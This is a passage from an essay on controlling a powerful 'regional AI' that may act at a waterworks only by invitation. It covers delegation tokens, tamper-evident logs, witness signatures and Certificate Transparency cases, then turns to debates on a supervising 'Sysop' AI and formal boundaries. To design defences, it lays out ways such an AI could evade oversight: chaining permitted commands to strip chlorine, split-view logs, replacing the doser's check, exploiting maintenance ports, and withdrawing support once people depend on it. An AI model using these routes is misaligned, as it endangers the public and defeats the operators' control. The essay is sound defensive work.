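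Interest in tokens has grown since people began letting AI agents make bookings, read email and change company records. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the login systems that websites already use. In this design, one token identifies the user and another identifies the AI agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and contains the agent's limits and an expiry time. It may also include an address where services can record what the agent does.

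Their typical case is a person who sends out an assistant. Szabo traces the word "authority" in computer security to the law of master and servant, in which mechanisms limit the servant and nobody questions the master. He considers this model unfit for parties who distrust each other. An invitation is more like a licence in property law, a revocable permission to use someone else's property, such as a diner's permission to be in a restaurant.

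In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that the party an agent acts for can withdraw the agent's mandate, but only the agent's owner can shut it down, and the two may be different. The waterworks can withdraw its invitation, but the regional AI will keep running on its company's computers, so the waterworks must enforce every limit on its own side.

Most of the technical advice from South and colleagues still applies after this change of roles. They distinguish limiting an agent's task ("draft a financial report") from limiting its resources (this folder, read-only). Task limits in ordinary language are too ambiguous to enforce on their own, and attackers can persuade a language model to ignore them. Resource limits work even if someone has tricked the agent or its goals are wrong, because ordinary software enforces them. The paper therefore recommends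 precise resource rules as the foundation. A language model can draft the rules from a plain request, and the user then corrects and approves them.

The drafting step is more dangerous when the recipient is the stronger party. In one example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of what it may access, which either the user or the project-management agent then approves. If the regional AI did the same, it would be drafting its own limits, and the local agent would have to notice any unnecessary line. South and colleagues warn that reviewers may miss subtle errors and that longer policies are harder to check.

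It seems safer for the waterworks to draft invitations itself from a short list of standard repairs, with limits its engineers set in advance for each. The regional AI could ask for a particular repair or explain why none fits, but it wouldn't supply the wording. The plant would lose some flexibility, but its engineers could examine twenty standard invitations far more carefully than a new one at three in the morning.

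The plant would also have to consider who confirms identities. The system that South and colleagues extend relies on a provider such as Google to vouch for users and agents. If the regional AI's company were the provider, it might be able to vouch for a false local agent. The plant can avoid this by having engineers store the local agent's public key in the checking program when they install it.

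### What a token cannot express

The local agent's goal is to restore the right amount of chlorine in the water. It can write "purpose: fix the dosing fault" in the token, but the checking program can't decide whether a command serves that purpose. The regional AI could end the fault reports by recalibrating a sensor, raising the dose to compensate for a worn part or silencing the alarm. A list of permitted operations could leave out silencing the alarm. The invitation is easiest to write for a repair the local agent could have done itself, but here the agent doesn't know what is wrong, so it can't list exactly the operations needed.

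The meaning of a list can also change after the local agent signs it. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that adds a delete command. Older tokens that didn't restrict operations would now allow deletion. The paper suggests that the service refuse the new command unless a token explicitly permits it, or that each token apply only to the versions of the service it names. A software update for the doser at pump 3 would need the same precaution.

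Even a precise list can permit a harmful combination of commands. Suppose the invitation lets the regional AI shift the chlorine sensor's reading by up to 0.5 milligrams per litre and set the target reading anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, both of which are reasonable for a repair. The regional AI could stay within both limits while making the sensor read 0.5 too high and setting the target to 0.5. The doser would then cut the chlorine until the sensor read 0.5, by which time the water would contain no chlorine.

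The plant could add a rule that the target minus the shift must be at least 0.5, but only if somebody had thought of this combination. Twenty permitted operations allow 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten steps, even ignoring the numbers that go with each step. Limiting the result is more practical. A separate sensor, which the invitation doesn't cover, could close the wrapper and restore a safe dose whenever the chlorine falls below 0.4. This would catch every way of removing the chlorine, including unforeseen ones. It wouldn't catch other kinds of harm, and it would act only after the level had begun to fall.

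Harmful combinations of invitations across several plants are harder to prevent. Suppose five plants on the same water main each invite the regional AI to close one valve for a repair. Closing any one valve is harmless, but closing all five at once could cause a pressure surge that bursts the main. Each checking program checks only its own plant's invitation and would correctly accept it. The plants could share a record of open invitations, but someone would still need to recognise the danger in time. A relief valve on the main would release the pressure whatever the cause.

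## From 1991: logs that expose uninvited intervention

A shared record of open invitations would help the five plants only if nobody could secretly change it afterwards. The same is true of any record of what the regional AI did at pump 3. An ordinary log is a file that whoever administers the computer can edit. Cryptographers have found ways to make such edits detectable, even when the log's keeper makes them.

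### Linking each entry to the last

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. An inventor who keeps dated notes in one can't easily add a page later, because the pages are numbered and sewn in. Digital files have no such protection, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to date the data itself that would work even if the time-stamping service was dishonest.

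In their main method, a client sends the service the hash of a document and gets back a signed certificate. The certificate for request n contains:

```
Cₙ = (n, time, client, document hash, Lₙ)
Lₙ = (time, client and document hash of request n − 1, H(Lₙ₋₁))
```

Each link Lₙ includes a hash of the link before it, so every certificate fixes the whole history up to that point. The service can't back-date a document, because the certificates it issued next would have to refer to that document, and other clients already hold them. It also can't prepare a certificate for a future date, because the certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. The service tells each client who made the next request, so a sceptic can follow the chain from client to client. A dishonest service could still invent an entire false chain, long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would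 give up checking it.

Publishing the latest hash where everyone can see it makes a false chain much harder to pass off as real. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show its then-current hash printed in the New York Times. If Surety rewrote an old entry, the recomputed hash would no longer match the one in the printed newspapers.

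A second method in the 1991 paper needs no central service. The document's hash selects k clients by a rule that nobody can manipulate, and each client signs the hash and the time. A forger has to keep altering the document until its hash happens to select only accomplices. If half of all clients are dishonest and k is 40, this takes about a trillion attempts.

### Entries made before a break-in

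The waterworks would probably keep its log on a computer at the plant, which the regional AI might one day take over. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, showed in 1998 how to protect the entries that such a computer made before it fell. The computer starts with a secret key A₀, which a trusted machine elsewhere also knows. For each entry j, it does the following:

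1. It extends a hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, entry j).
2. It computes a tag with the current key: Zⱼ = HMAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

If the regional AI takes over after entry 500, it finds only the key A₅₀₁. It can't work backwards to the earlier keys, so it can't make valid tags for altered versions of the first 500 entries. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₀, so it will find any change. The regional AI could still delete entries, but the trusted machine would detect the gap when it next received the log. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires hardware that can only add entries, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

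They also say that nothing can protect entries made after a takeover, because from then on the computer writes whatever the intruder wants. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a 2006 message in which Kelsey repeated the warning that such logs work only if the machine is uncompromised when it writes them. The method would therefore protect the record of Monday's repair from an intruder who arrives on Tuesday, but it would not record the intrusion.

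### Checking a log without reading all of it

To verify one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to go through every entry since. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated in 2009 that this might take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes. It used a version of the Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash combines the two hashes below it. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

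```
                   root
               /          \
          h1234            h5678
         /     \          /     \
       h12     h34      h56     h78
      /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on up to the root, which depends on every entry. Suppose the local agent has the root and wants to know whether the log contains entry 3, its invitation for pump 3. The log's operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of h4, h12 and h5678. The local agent then computes:

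```
h3    = H(entry 3)
h34   = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the result equals the root the verifier already has, entry 3 is in the log. The operator can't fake a proof without finding two inputs with the same hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of eight entries needs three hashes and a log of about a million (2²⁰) needs twenty.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the local agent saw the root H(h1234, h56) when the log had six entries, and now sees the root for eight. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The local agent recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and computes the new one, H(h1234, H(h56, h78)), from all three. If both match the roots it saw, the first six entries have not changed. The local agent can check this without reading any of them.

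Neither proof has any effect unless somebody asks for it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with what it covers. They suggest auditors check a random sample, since an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. If auditors check 5% of roots, an operator who tampers 100 times has a 0.6% chance of escaping, but one who tampers once has a 95% chance. One uninvited visit may be all a controller needs, so a waterworks with a few entries a month should check every one.

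### DigiNotar

The largest use of these trees so far followed a disaster in the system that identifies websites. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to that name. A certificate authority signs it, and the browser accepts certificates from every authority on its list. Any of those authorities can therefore vouch for a false google.com without Google's invitation.

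In 2011 an intruder did this through DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (2012), the investigation report by the security company Fox-IT, dates the first break-in to 17 June and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August somebody publicly posted a false certificate it had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google from roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

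Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate-issuing servers, and DigiNotar kept the logs on those same servers. Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so suspicious entries were only weak evidence of misuse, and a log without any gave no assurance that a server had not been misused. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that an independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year.

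The investigators learned more from a smartcard than from some of the logs. A server could sign only with a key that staff had activated with a card, and the card for one server had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, the intruder could not have issued certificates with that server's keys, whatever its logs contained. For the other servers, DigiNotar had no record of when staff had used the cards.

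### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar breach led to Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public logs that the authorities don't control. Such a log is a transparency log, an append-only public record whose operator can't alter or hide entries without leaving proof. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how it works:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to one or more logs.
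2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which amounts to a promise to include the entry.
3. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate, and the browser can refuse a certificate that lacks them.
4. The owner of google.com, or anyone else, regularly asks the logs for new entries and looks for certificates that the owner did not request.
5. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the signed timestamp is evidence against it.

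The logs make it hard for an authority to use a false certificate secretly, though it can still issue one, and they work only if browsers require step 3. Google's Chrome browser began requiring it in January 2015, at first only for "extended validation" certificates, which are supposed to involve stricter checks of the owner's identity. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that in September of that year Thawte, an authority belonging to the security company Symantec, was found to have logged an extended validation certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised.

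Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Without the logs, Google would have had only Symantec's account.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that the certificates were for internal testing and that the wrong addresses were entered by mistake. Fina also said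 it had destroyed the matching secret keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence that the certificates had been misused.

All twelve certificates were in public logs. Fina had issued the first more than 18 months before somebody pointed out the problem on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported it through Cloudflare's official security channel, but staff misclassified both reports. The company acted on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. A Cloudflare engineer confirmed in the thread *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1 by Fina RDC 2020* (2025) that Fina had no permission to issue the certificates.

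Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice because it runs logs and alerts its customers to unexpected certificates. But its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, and its filters could not handle the number of certificates it legitimately obtained. The alerts were so noisy that it had not turned them on for all its own names.

The discovery also depended on luck. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most of the programs that use 1.1.1.1 for look-ups don't. A malicious authority could have left the certificates out of the logs and still had them accepted by any of those programs that trusted it. Some would have trusted Fina, because it was on Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities.

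The case shows why the waterworks needs someone to read its log and respond to it. The plant expects only a few invitations a month, so a person can read them all, which is a great advantage over Cloudflare. The alerts should go to somebody with the authority to act on them, and the engineers should occasionally add a false entry to see whether anyone responds.

### Different logs for different readers

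A reader can check that a log is consistent with what that reader saw before, but not that other readers see the same log. Suppose the regional AI's company operates the log. The company could show the plant's doser a tree that includes an uninvited command and show the local agent a tree that omits it. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency test. This is called a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent it. They conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedy to other work.

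One remedy is gossip, in which readers share the signed roots they receive with one another. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients immediately forward each root to auditors, who request consistency proofs between roots from different clients. If the operator has split the log, no such proof exists, and the two signed roots are evidence of the split. But a controller that runs the plant's internet connection could block the gossip.

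In 2016 Ewa Syta and colleagues proposed CoSi, a method that works even then. Independent witnesses check and sign each statement before anybody accepts it. CoSi combines their signatures into one, much as threshold signature schemes do, and attaches it to the statement, so the recipient can check it without contacting anyone. In a prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses signed in under two seconds.

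Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if given a consistency proof between the two. If readers require signatures from t of n witnesses, the operator needs t signatures on each version of the log to maintain a split view. Any two sets of t witnesses share at least 2t − n members, and those members would have to be dishonest. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, corrupting one witness is enough. With a threshold of four, the operator has to corrupt three, but two failed witnesses can halt the log.

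By 2025, companies and volunteers were running witnesses that served several logs through a common interface called tlog-witness. Their signatures include the time, so the local agent can refuse any root that the witnesses signed more than, say, an hour ago. Without this check, an operator could also deceive the agent by showing it an old root and withholding all later entries. These witnesses generally check only that the log has grown properly, so they would still sign a root that covers a forged invitation.

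The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published Laurie and colleagues' design as an experiment, not a standard. It is now considering a bigger change. The draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) has an authority issue a certificate by adding it to a log. Other parties, called cosigners, check that the log is operating correctly and sign its state, and some also keep a full copy. The certificate consists of its contents, an inclusion proof and the cosigners' signatures.

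Their main reason is that signatures that should withstand quantum computers are much longer than today's, 2,420 bytes instead of 64 for one common type, and a certificate with two log timestamps needs several. The change would also close a gap, since a website would present proof that its certificate is in a log instead of the log's promise to add it. Another IETF group, SCITT, has designed a service that issues receipts for signed statements on any subject, which is closer to what a waterworks would need.

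### A log for the waterworks

Haber and Stornetta had an idea for telephone exchanges that fits the invitation rule well. An exchange could refuse to connect a call until it received linking information from the call before. Making the call and recording it would then be one event. In the same way, the doser at pump 3 could refuse any command that doesn't come with proof that the log contains it:

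1. The local agent and its quorum sign the invitation, and the issuing program enters it in the log.
2. The regional AI wants to set the dose to 1.1. It submits this command to the log, with the invitation's identifier and a serial number.
3. The log adds the command and sends its new root to five witnesses, such as neighbouring towns, the county inspector and a university. Each checks that the log has only grown, and signs.
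4. The log returns a receipt, consisting of the inclusion proof, the root and at least four witness signatures.
5. A small computer in the doser checks the receipt against public keys that the engineers installed. It checks that the command falls within the logged invitation and that the serial number is new, and only then changes the dose.

The doser can check the receipt offline. In a log of a million entries, a receipt with four ordinary signatures takes up less than a kilobyte. The witnesses may take a second or two to respond, which is fine for a repair but too slow for a pump that adjusts itself continuously. For such a pump, the regional AI could log a target and a range, and the pump's software could make small adjustments within that range.

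The doser must also require receipts from the local agent, or the regional AI could avoid the log by posing as that agent. But if every command needs a receipt, the town couldn't adjust its own chlorine if the log failed. The plant could keep a manual control that only someone at the pump can use, with a counter that records each use.

The third part of the design is a record of what actually happened. The local agent should have its own sensors for chlorine, flow and the power drawn by each pump, connected to a recorder that accepts no outside commands. The recorder could protect its entries with Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys, and send a hash of the latest ones to the log every hour, so that even the local agent couldn't rewrite them later. A separate program then looks for an explanation of each change e in the sensor record. It needs a logged command c for which:

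```
device(c) = device(e)
time(c) ≤ time(e) ≤ time(c) + d
e is the effect that c should have had
```

Here d is the longest time the device takes to respond. The command must also come from the local agent itself or fall within a valid logged invitation. Comparing the records shows more than any one of them could:

| Invitation in log | Command in log | Change at sensors | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
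| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, if the change is the expected one |
| No | Yes | Yes | The doser's receipt check has failed |
| No | No | Yes | Somebody went around the doser's check, or a part has broken |
| Yes | Yes | No | The doser or a sensor is faulty, or somebody has tampered with it |

Matching is difficult because many changes in water treatment happen without anyone ordering them, such as chlorine falling on hot days or pumps wearing out. If the program reports every unexplained change, the engineers will soon ignore its reports, as Cloudflare did with its alerts. But the regional AI can make small changes without being reported if the program reports only large ones. The engineers could set tight limits for changes that are dangerous or have few natural causes, such as a change to a doser's software, and looser limits for changes like a drop in chlorine on a hot day.

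### An intruder who writes nothing

One objection to relying on these logs is that an intruder has no reason to make an entry. DigiNotar's intruder controlled the servers that wrote the logs, and Schneier and Kelsey had already conceded that no cryptography would help in that situation.

The receipt requirement answers part of the objection, because the regional AI then needs the log entry to get anything done. Even if it steals the local agent's and the quorum's keys and forges a perfect invitation, the doser will ignore the invitation until it and the command are in a log that the witnesses have signed. This records the theft where the local agent will look. Browsers likewise made logging a condition of acceptance, but the programs that use 1.1.1.1 did not, although they could benefit from the same logs.

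The requirement works only for actions that pass through the check. If the regional AI can replace the doser's software, it can remove the check. It could also bypass the check by using a forgotten maintenance port or cutting the power to the pump. In these cases the sensor record is the only defence, and it shows the result but not the cause. The regional AI must also be unable to tamper with the sensors, or it could hide the result.

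Uninvited reading is harder to expose than uninvited action. If the regional AI copies the billing records, no sensor shows a change. The plant's database could require a receipt for each query, as the doser does for each command. But somebody who steals a backup disc or exploits a covert channel doesn't query the database, so logs don't solve Lampson's problem of silent leaks.

An invitation that the regional AI obtained by threats will look proper in the log, but the log can still help a later investigation. If a plant used to invite the regional AI twice a year and now invites it twice a week, something has probably changed at the plant, and anyone who reads the entries can see the increase.

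Finally, a log only gives evidence after the event, so an overdose of chlorine may reach the town before anybody has read the entry. For repairs that aren't urgent, the doser could wait an hour before obeying a command, which would give the local agent or the engineer time to cancel it. Beyond that, the log can only deter uninvited intervention, and deterrence depends on consequences. Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority that misbehaves, which would end its business. A town that depends on the regional AI for repairs may have no comparable penalty to threaten.

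### Keeping the contents secret

A saboteur could also use a public log to find weaknesses. From an entry inviting the regional AI to repair the dosing fault at pump 3, the saboteur would learn that pump 3 has a dosing fault. Publishing only the hash of the invitation would not conceal much. With 12 pumps, 20 standard repairs and 1,440 possible starting minutes in a day, there are only 345,600 likely invitations, and a computer could hash them all in less than a second.

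Jonathan Frankle and colleagues dealt with a more serious version of this problem in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). American federal judges approve orders for electronic surveillance under seal, and often forbid the technology companies that receive them to tell the people concerned. The secrecy keeps suspects from sabotaging an investigation, but it also keeps the public from knowing whether anybody is abusing the power. Frankle and colleagues proposed a public log with three kinds of cryptographic protection:

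- A commitment is a hash of the order together with a long random number, c = H(order, r). Nobody can guess the order from c, but the judge can't later substitute a different order. Revealing the order and r proves what c stood for. Police and companies publish commitments to their own actions as well.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows that hidden data meets some condition without revealing the data. A company could use one to prove that what it handed over stayed within what the judge had allowed.
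- Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. The courts could publish the total number of orders of each type without disclosing any individual case.

They built a prototype and found it efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary. The cryptography shows that the published records agree with one another, but not that a judge was right to sign or that the police carried out no surveillance outside the system. A company could help with the second problem by refusing any order that isn't in the log, which is the receipt requirement again.

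The waterworks could borrow the commitments and the proofs. The log would show that the plant had issued an invitation at nine o'clock, but a commitment would hide the pump and the type of repair. With each command, the regional AI would supply a proof that the hidden dose was within the hidden limits. The engineer and the inspector would see the hidden details immediately, and everyone else would see them after 30 days.

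Hiding log entries also keeps outsiders from spotting problems. People outside Cloudflare found the certificates for 1.1.1.1 by reading public entries, while the company's own monitoring missed them. If only the engineer and the inspector can read the waterworks' entries for the first month, no outsider can catch what they miss until the month is over. The plant should therefore hide as little as it can, and keep the time of each visit and the visitor's name public.

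## From 2001: proposals for a supervising AI that needs permission

Tokens, quorums and logs are ways to enforce a decision, already made, that the controller must wait for an invitation. Whether a very powerful AI ought to wait is a separate question. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), described a benevolent AI that would protect everyone without waiting to be asked.

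### One operating system for everybody

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the Sysop Scenario, named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. An AI far more intelligent than people, and friendly towards them, would become the operating system of the solar system and later of all human space. People would hardly notice it. They could do anything with matter they owned, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that the scenario sounded like a child's fantasy, but offered it to show that unlimited power need not be intrusive.

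Yudkowsky was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which vast numbers of minds live as software in independent communities called polises. The polises are at peace, and he thought the novel never explained why. He did not know whether attack or defence would have the advantage once technology reached its limits, but he thought either would lead to disaster.

If attack has the advantage over defense, one aggressor is enough. Suppose each new superintelligent AI founds its own community and has a 1% chance of being an aggressor. With 100 of them, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

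If defence has the advantage, nobody can get into a "hell polis", his term for a community whose rulers create and torture trillions of victims.

A Sysop would prevent both disasters because it would run underneath every community and step in when somebody tried to abuse another mind. Even on an Earth set aside for people who wanted to live as before, it would watch for anyone using a home computer to create an AI that could suffer. The Sysop would need no invitation because it would be present from the start. This scenario is the main argument against a pure invitation rule, which would keep a supervising AI out of the torturer's domain as well as the waterworks.

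The argument is stronger for the first disaster than for the second. If the Sysop also has a 1% chance of going wrong, that is a much smaller risk than a 63% chance of an unstoppable aggressor. But suppose defence has the advantage and there are 100 communities of equal size. On average, one of them goes wrong and 1% of people suffer. With a Sysop the average is also 1%, but it comes from a 1% chance that everybody suffers and nobody is left outside to help. The Sysop could still be better here, because its makers might take more care over it and because a cruel community could create far more victims than its original share of the population.

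Yudkowsky expected a friendly AI to choose the Sysop Scenario because of the facts, and did not think programmers should build it in. He thought that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved, and saw no reason to fear the same of minds in general. But if it turned out that no single entity could be trusted with power, he expected the AI to choose independent civilisations instead. In either case, the AI decides how much power it should have, which Sparrow calls domination, however kind the AI is.

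### Could anyone leave?

In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked on a mailing list what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way over the ages. He asked whether a person could take direct control of their own computing hardware and leave the Sysop for good, whether two friends could leave together, and whether all the Sysop's clients could unanimously decide to abandon it.

Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) that nobody would have programmed the Sysop to stay in charge. It would be a friendly superintelligence that had concluded the arrangement served people best. In a catastrophe severe enough to break the arrangement, it would reach a different conclusion, and people could then leave "Sysop-free" in a lifeboat. He added that torture and child abuse might return to the universe, but only because the alternative was extinction.

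Yudkowsky did not answer the questions about leaving one by one. His reply makes departure depend on the Sysop's judgement that its services are no longer best, so a unanimous vote would count only as evidence for the Sysop to consider. Under an invitation rule, each client could end the arrangement in its own domain without giving a reason. But a torturer could do the same, and he would have to reject any right to leave that also covered the torturer's victims.

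### Security without a guardian

Mark Miller, whose work on capabilities underlies much of the technical case for invitations, began from the opposite assumption. In a 1997 talk he argued that secure software could serve some of the functions of law, since a contract or property right written into it can take effect without a court. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), an annotated list of work on protecting the boundaries of people and other agents, reports that Miller thinks the danger comes from gross imbalances of power and has little to do with AI as such. He also thinks good security makes people safe even though threats remain.

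*Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Miller, applies this to a society of people and AI systems. The book proposes that they deal with one another as objects do in capability software, through requests that the other side can decline. No party has a built-in right to intervene in what the others do. The waterworks and the regional AI would each be a party, and an invitation would be a request from the waterworks to the AI.

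This offers an answer to the problem of Yudkowsky's aggressor, because anyone under attack can invite defenders into their own domain, and the defenders need not enter the attacker's. But it works only if the defenders can stop the attack when it arrives. If a weapon can get through any shield, they have to stop it before its owner uses it, which means entering the owner's domain uninvited. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether attack or defence has the advantage, a factual question that Yudkowsky left open.

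The sealed community is a harder case. Its victims have their own domains and could issue invitations, but their captors control all communication with the outside. One remedy is to require communities to agree to inspections in advance as a condition of connecting to everyone else. This preserves the principle of consent for communities that want to trade, but doesn't address a community that wants only to be left alone.

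### Boundaries as a mathematical rule

Since 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define what it means to stay out of somebody's domain. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space or of an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. He treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, so an AI could respect a person's boundary without working out everything that person wants.

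His formal version uses a Markov blanket, a layer that separates an inside from an outside. Once an observer knows the state of the layer and the inside, learning about the outside doesn't help to predict what the inside does next. Critch divides the world into four parts. At the waterworks, they might be:

- V, the inside: the plant's settings and the local agent's memory.
- A, the active part of the boundary: the messages and commands the plant sends out.
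- P, the passive part: the plant's inbox and sensors.
- E, the environment: everything else, including the regional AI.

The amount by which the outside breaks in during one step is then:

```
infiltration = I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )
```

I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits that X and Y reveal about each other to somebody who already knows Z. Suppose the regional AI tosses a fair coin and writes the result directly into one of the plant's settings. The new setting reveals the toss, which could not have been predicted from the plant's earlier state, so the infiltration is one bit. If the regional AI instead sends the result as a message and the local agent copies it into the setting, the information arrives in P first, so the infiltration is zero.

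The definition is therefore more practical than strict noninterference, which would count any message that made a difference. But it also gives a score of zero to a false sensor reading or a threat that arrives through the inbox. It doesn't account for consent either, so a direct change to that setting scores one bit whether the local agent invited the regional AI to make it or the regional AI broke in.

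The researcher davidad wants to use boundaries in a proposal for safe AI called the Open Agency Architecture. Engineers would keep a superintelligent system isolated and accept from it only plans that carry out a limited task over a limited time and provably meet safety conditions. One condition is that a plan must not violate people's natural boundaries. An invitation is also limited in task and time, but in this architecture engineers check each plan before anyone acts on it.

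In Lakin and davidad (2024), *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. With boundaries alone, the patient and surgeon could not stop an overzealous protector from blocking the incision. They need a "boundary protocol", a recognised way to open a boundary by agreement. davidad thinks Critch's full vision of such protocols would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but he does not see how to fill in the mathematics.

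So it remains an open question how the formalism could represent verbal consent, an administrator's login or a request from one program to another. As a partial solution, the waterworks could borrow from conditional noninterference and ignore any infiltration that a valid invitation covers. This would check whether the regional AI kept to its terms, but not whether the local agent understood them or was free to refuse, which is most of what people mean by consent.

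Even a complete theory of boundaries would need additions. Davidad agrees with Chris Lakin that the designers would have to specify things like clean water and clean air separately, because no person's boundary contains them. A reader commenting on their exchange adds that some boundaries are a matter of choice. A town's authority over its affairs depends on local law and custom, and there may be no natural answer to how much of a toxin such as chlorine one person may feed another before it counts as a violation, so somebody has to set a limit.

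### Harm that crosses no boundary

A more serious objection is that a clever AI that wants to hurt a particular person, say the plant's duty engineer, could do so without crossing her boundary. It could use its own computers to create minds she would care about and make them suffer, without telling her, touching her, reading her files or changing anything she experiences. Adding rules against such harms one at a time can't make her safe, because an AI much cleverer than the designer will find other ways to hurt her, including ways no human would think of.

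On this argument, the boundary has to stop the AI from wanting to hurt her in the first place. The condition applies where a powerful AI acts on its own, takes its goals from billions of people by the same procedure for each, and gives everyone the same kind of boundary. It can be stated as follows:

*A person's boundary must include the decision about which preferences referring to that person the AI will adopt.*

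The condition covers the AI's preferences about each person, which two people can each control without conflict. If everyone's boundary instead covered all the outcomes they cared about, two people who wanted different things done with the same monument could each veto the other. Because the condition doesn't cover outcomes, it is necessary but not sufficient, since the AI might bear the engineer no ill will and still demolish a monument she loves.

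The condition is hard to enforce technically because the regional AI's goals take shape during training on its company's computers. To meet it, the plant would need a say in that training and a reliable way to verify the result. For now, the plant could at least ask for the right to see and reject any written objective that mentions it. An instruction such as "reduce Eastfield's maintenance costs" would then need Eastfield's agreement. This would catch objectives that the company chose openly but miss any that the AI picked up by accident.

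Even without malice, a supervising AI could do harm by withdrawing support that people depend on. A commenter on the compilation describes an AI that runs the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to manage without it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everybody dies, even though the AI never enters anyone's domain. The compilation's author replies that breaking a promise of support would count as a kind of theft. That helps only if there was a promise, so a town that relies on the regional AI should get one in writing and keep some engineers who can run the pumps without it.

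In the same discussion, the author considers allowing one violation to prevent several, so that the AI minimises the total. The author is wary of this because it comes close to judging every act by its overall results. Such a rule would also bring the Sysop back, since an AI that minimises violations everywhere has a reason to watch everyone.

### The emergency exception

A less sweeping response to Yudkowsky is to keep the invitation rule and add an emergency exception for a plant that is poisoning its town and doesn't ask for help. But neither the regional AI nor the local agent is suited to declare the emergency. The regional AI could enter at any time by declaring one. If only the local agent could declare one, the exception would add nothing to the invitation rule, because an agent that doesn't ask for help wouldn't declare an emergency either.

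The declaration should come from someone who gains nothing by it, such as the town's public health officer. The officer could hold an emergency signing key that works only when two chlorine sensors, which the regional AI can't access, have shown a dangerous level for 20 minutes. Both safeguards are needed because the officer might believe a false report from the regional AI, and the sensors might react to a change that the regional AI had caused upstream. The local agent should be able to object, but the officer should make the final decision, because a malfunctioning agent might object to its own repair.

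Many emergencies don't require the supervising AI to act uninvited. A simple automatic device can shut down the doser when the level becomes dangerous, and people can then take their time. The exception to the permission rule is worth having only where no safe resting state exists, for instance if stopping the pump would leave the hydrants dry during a fire.

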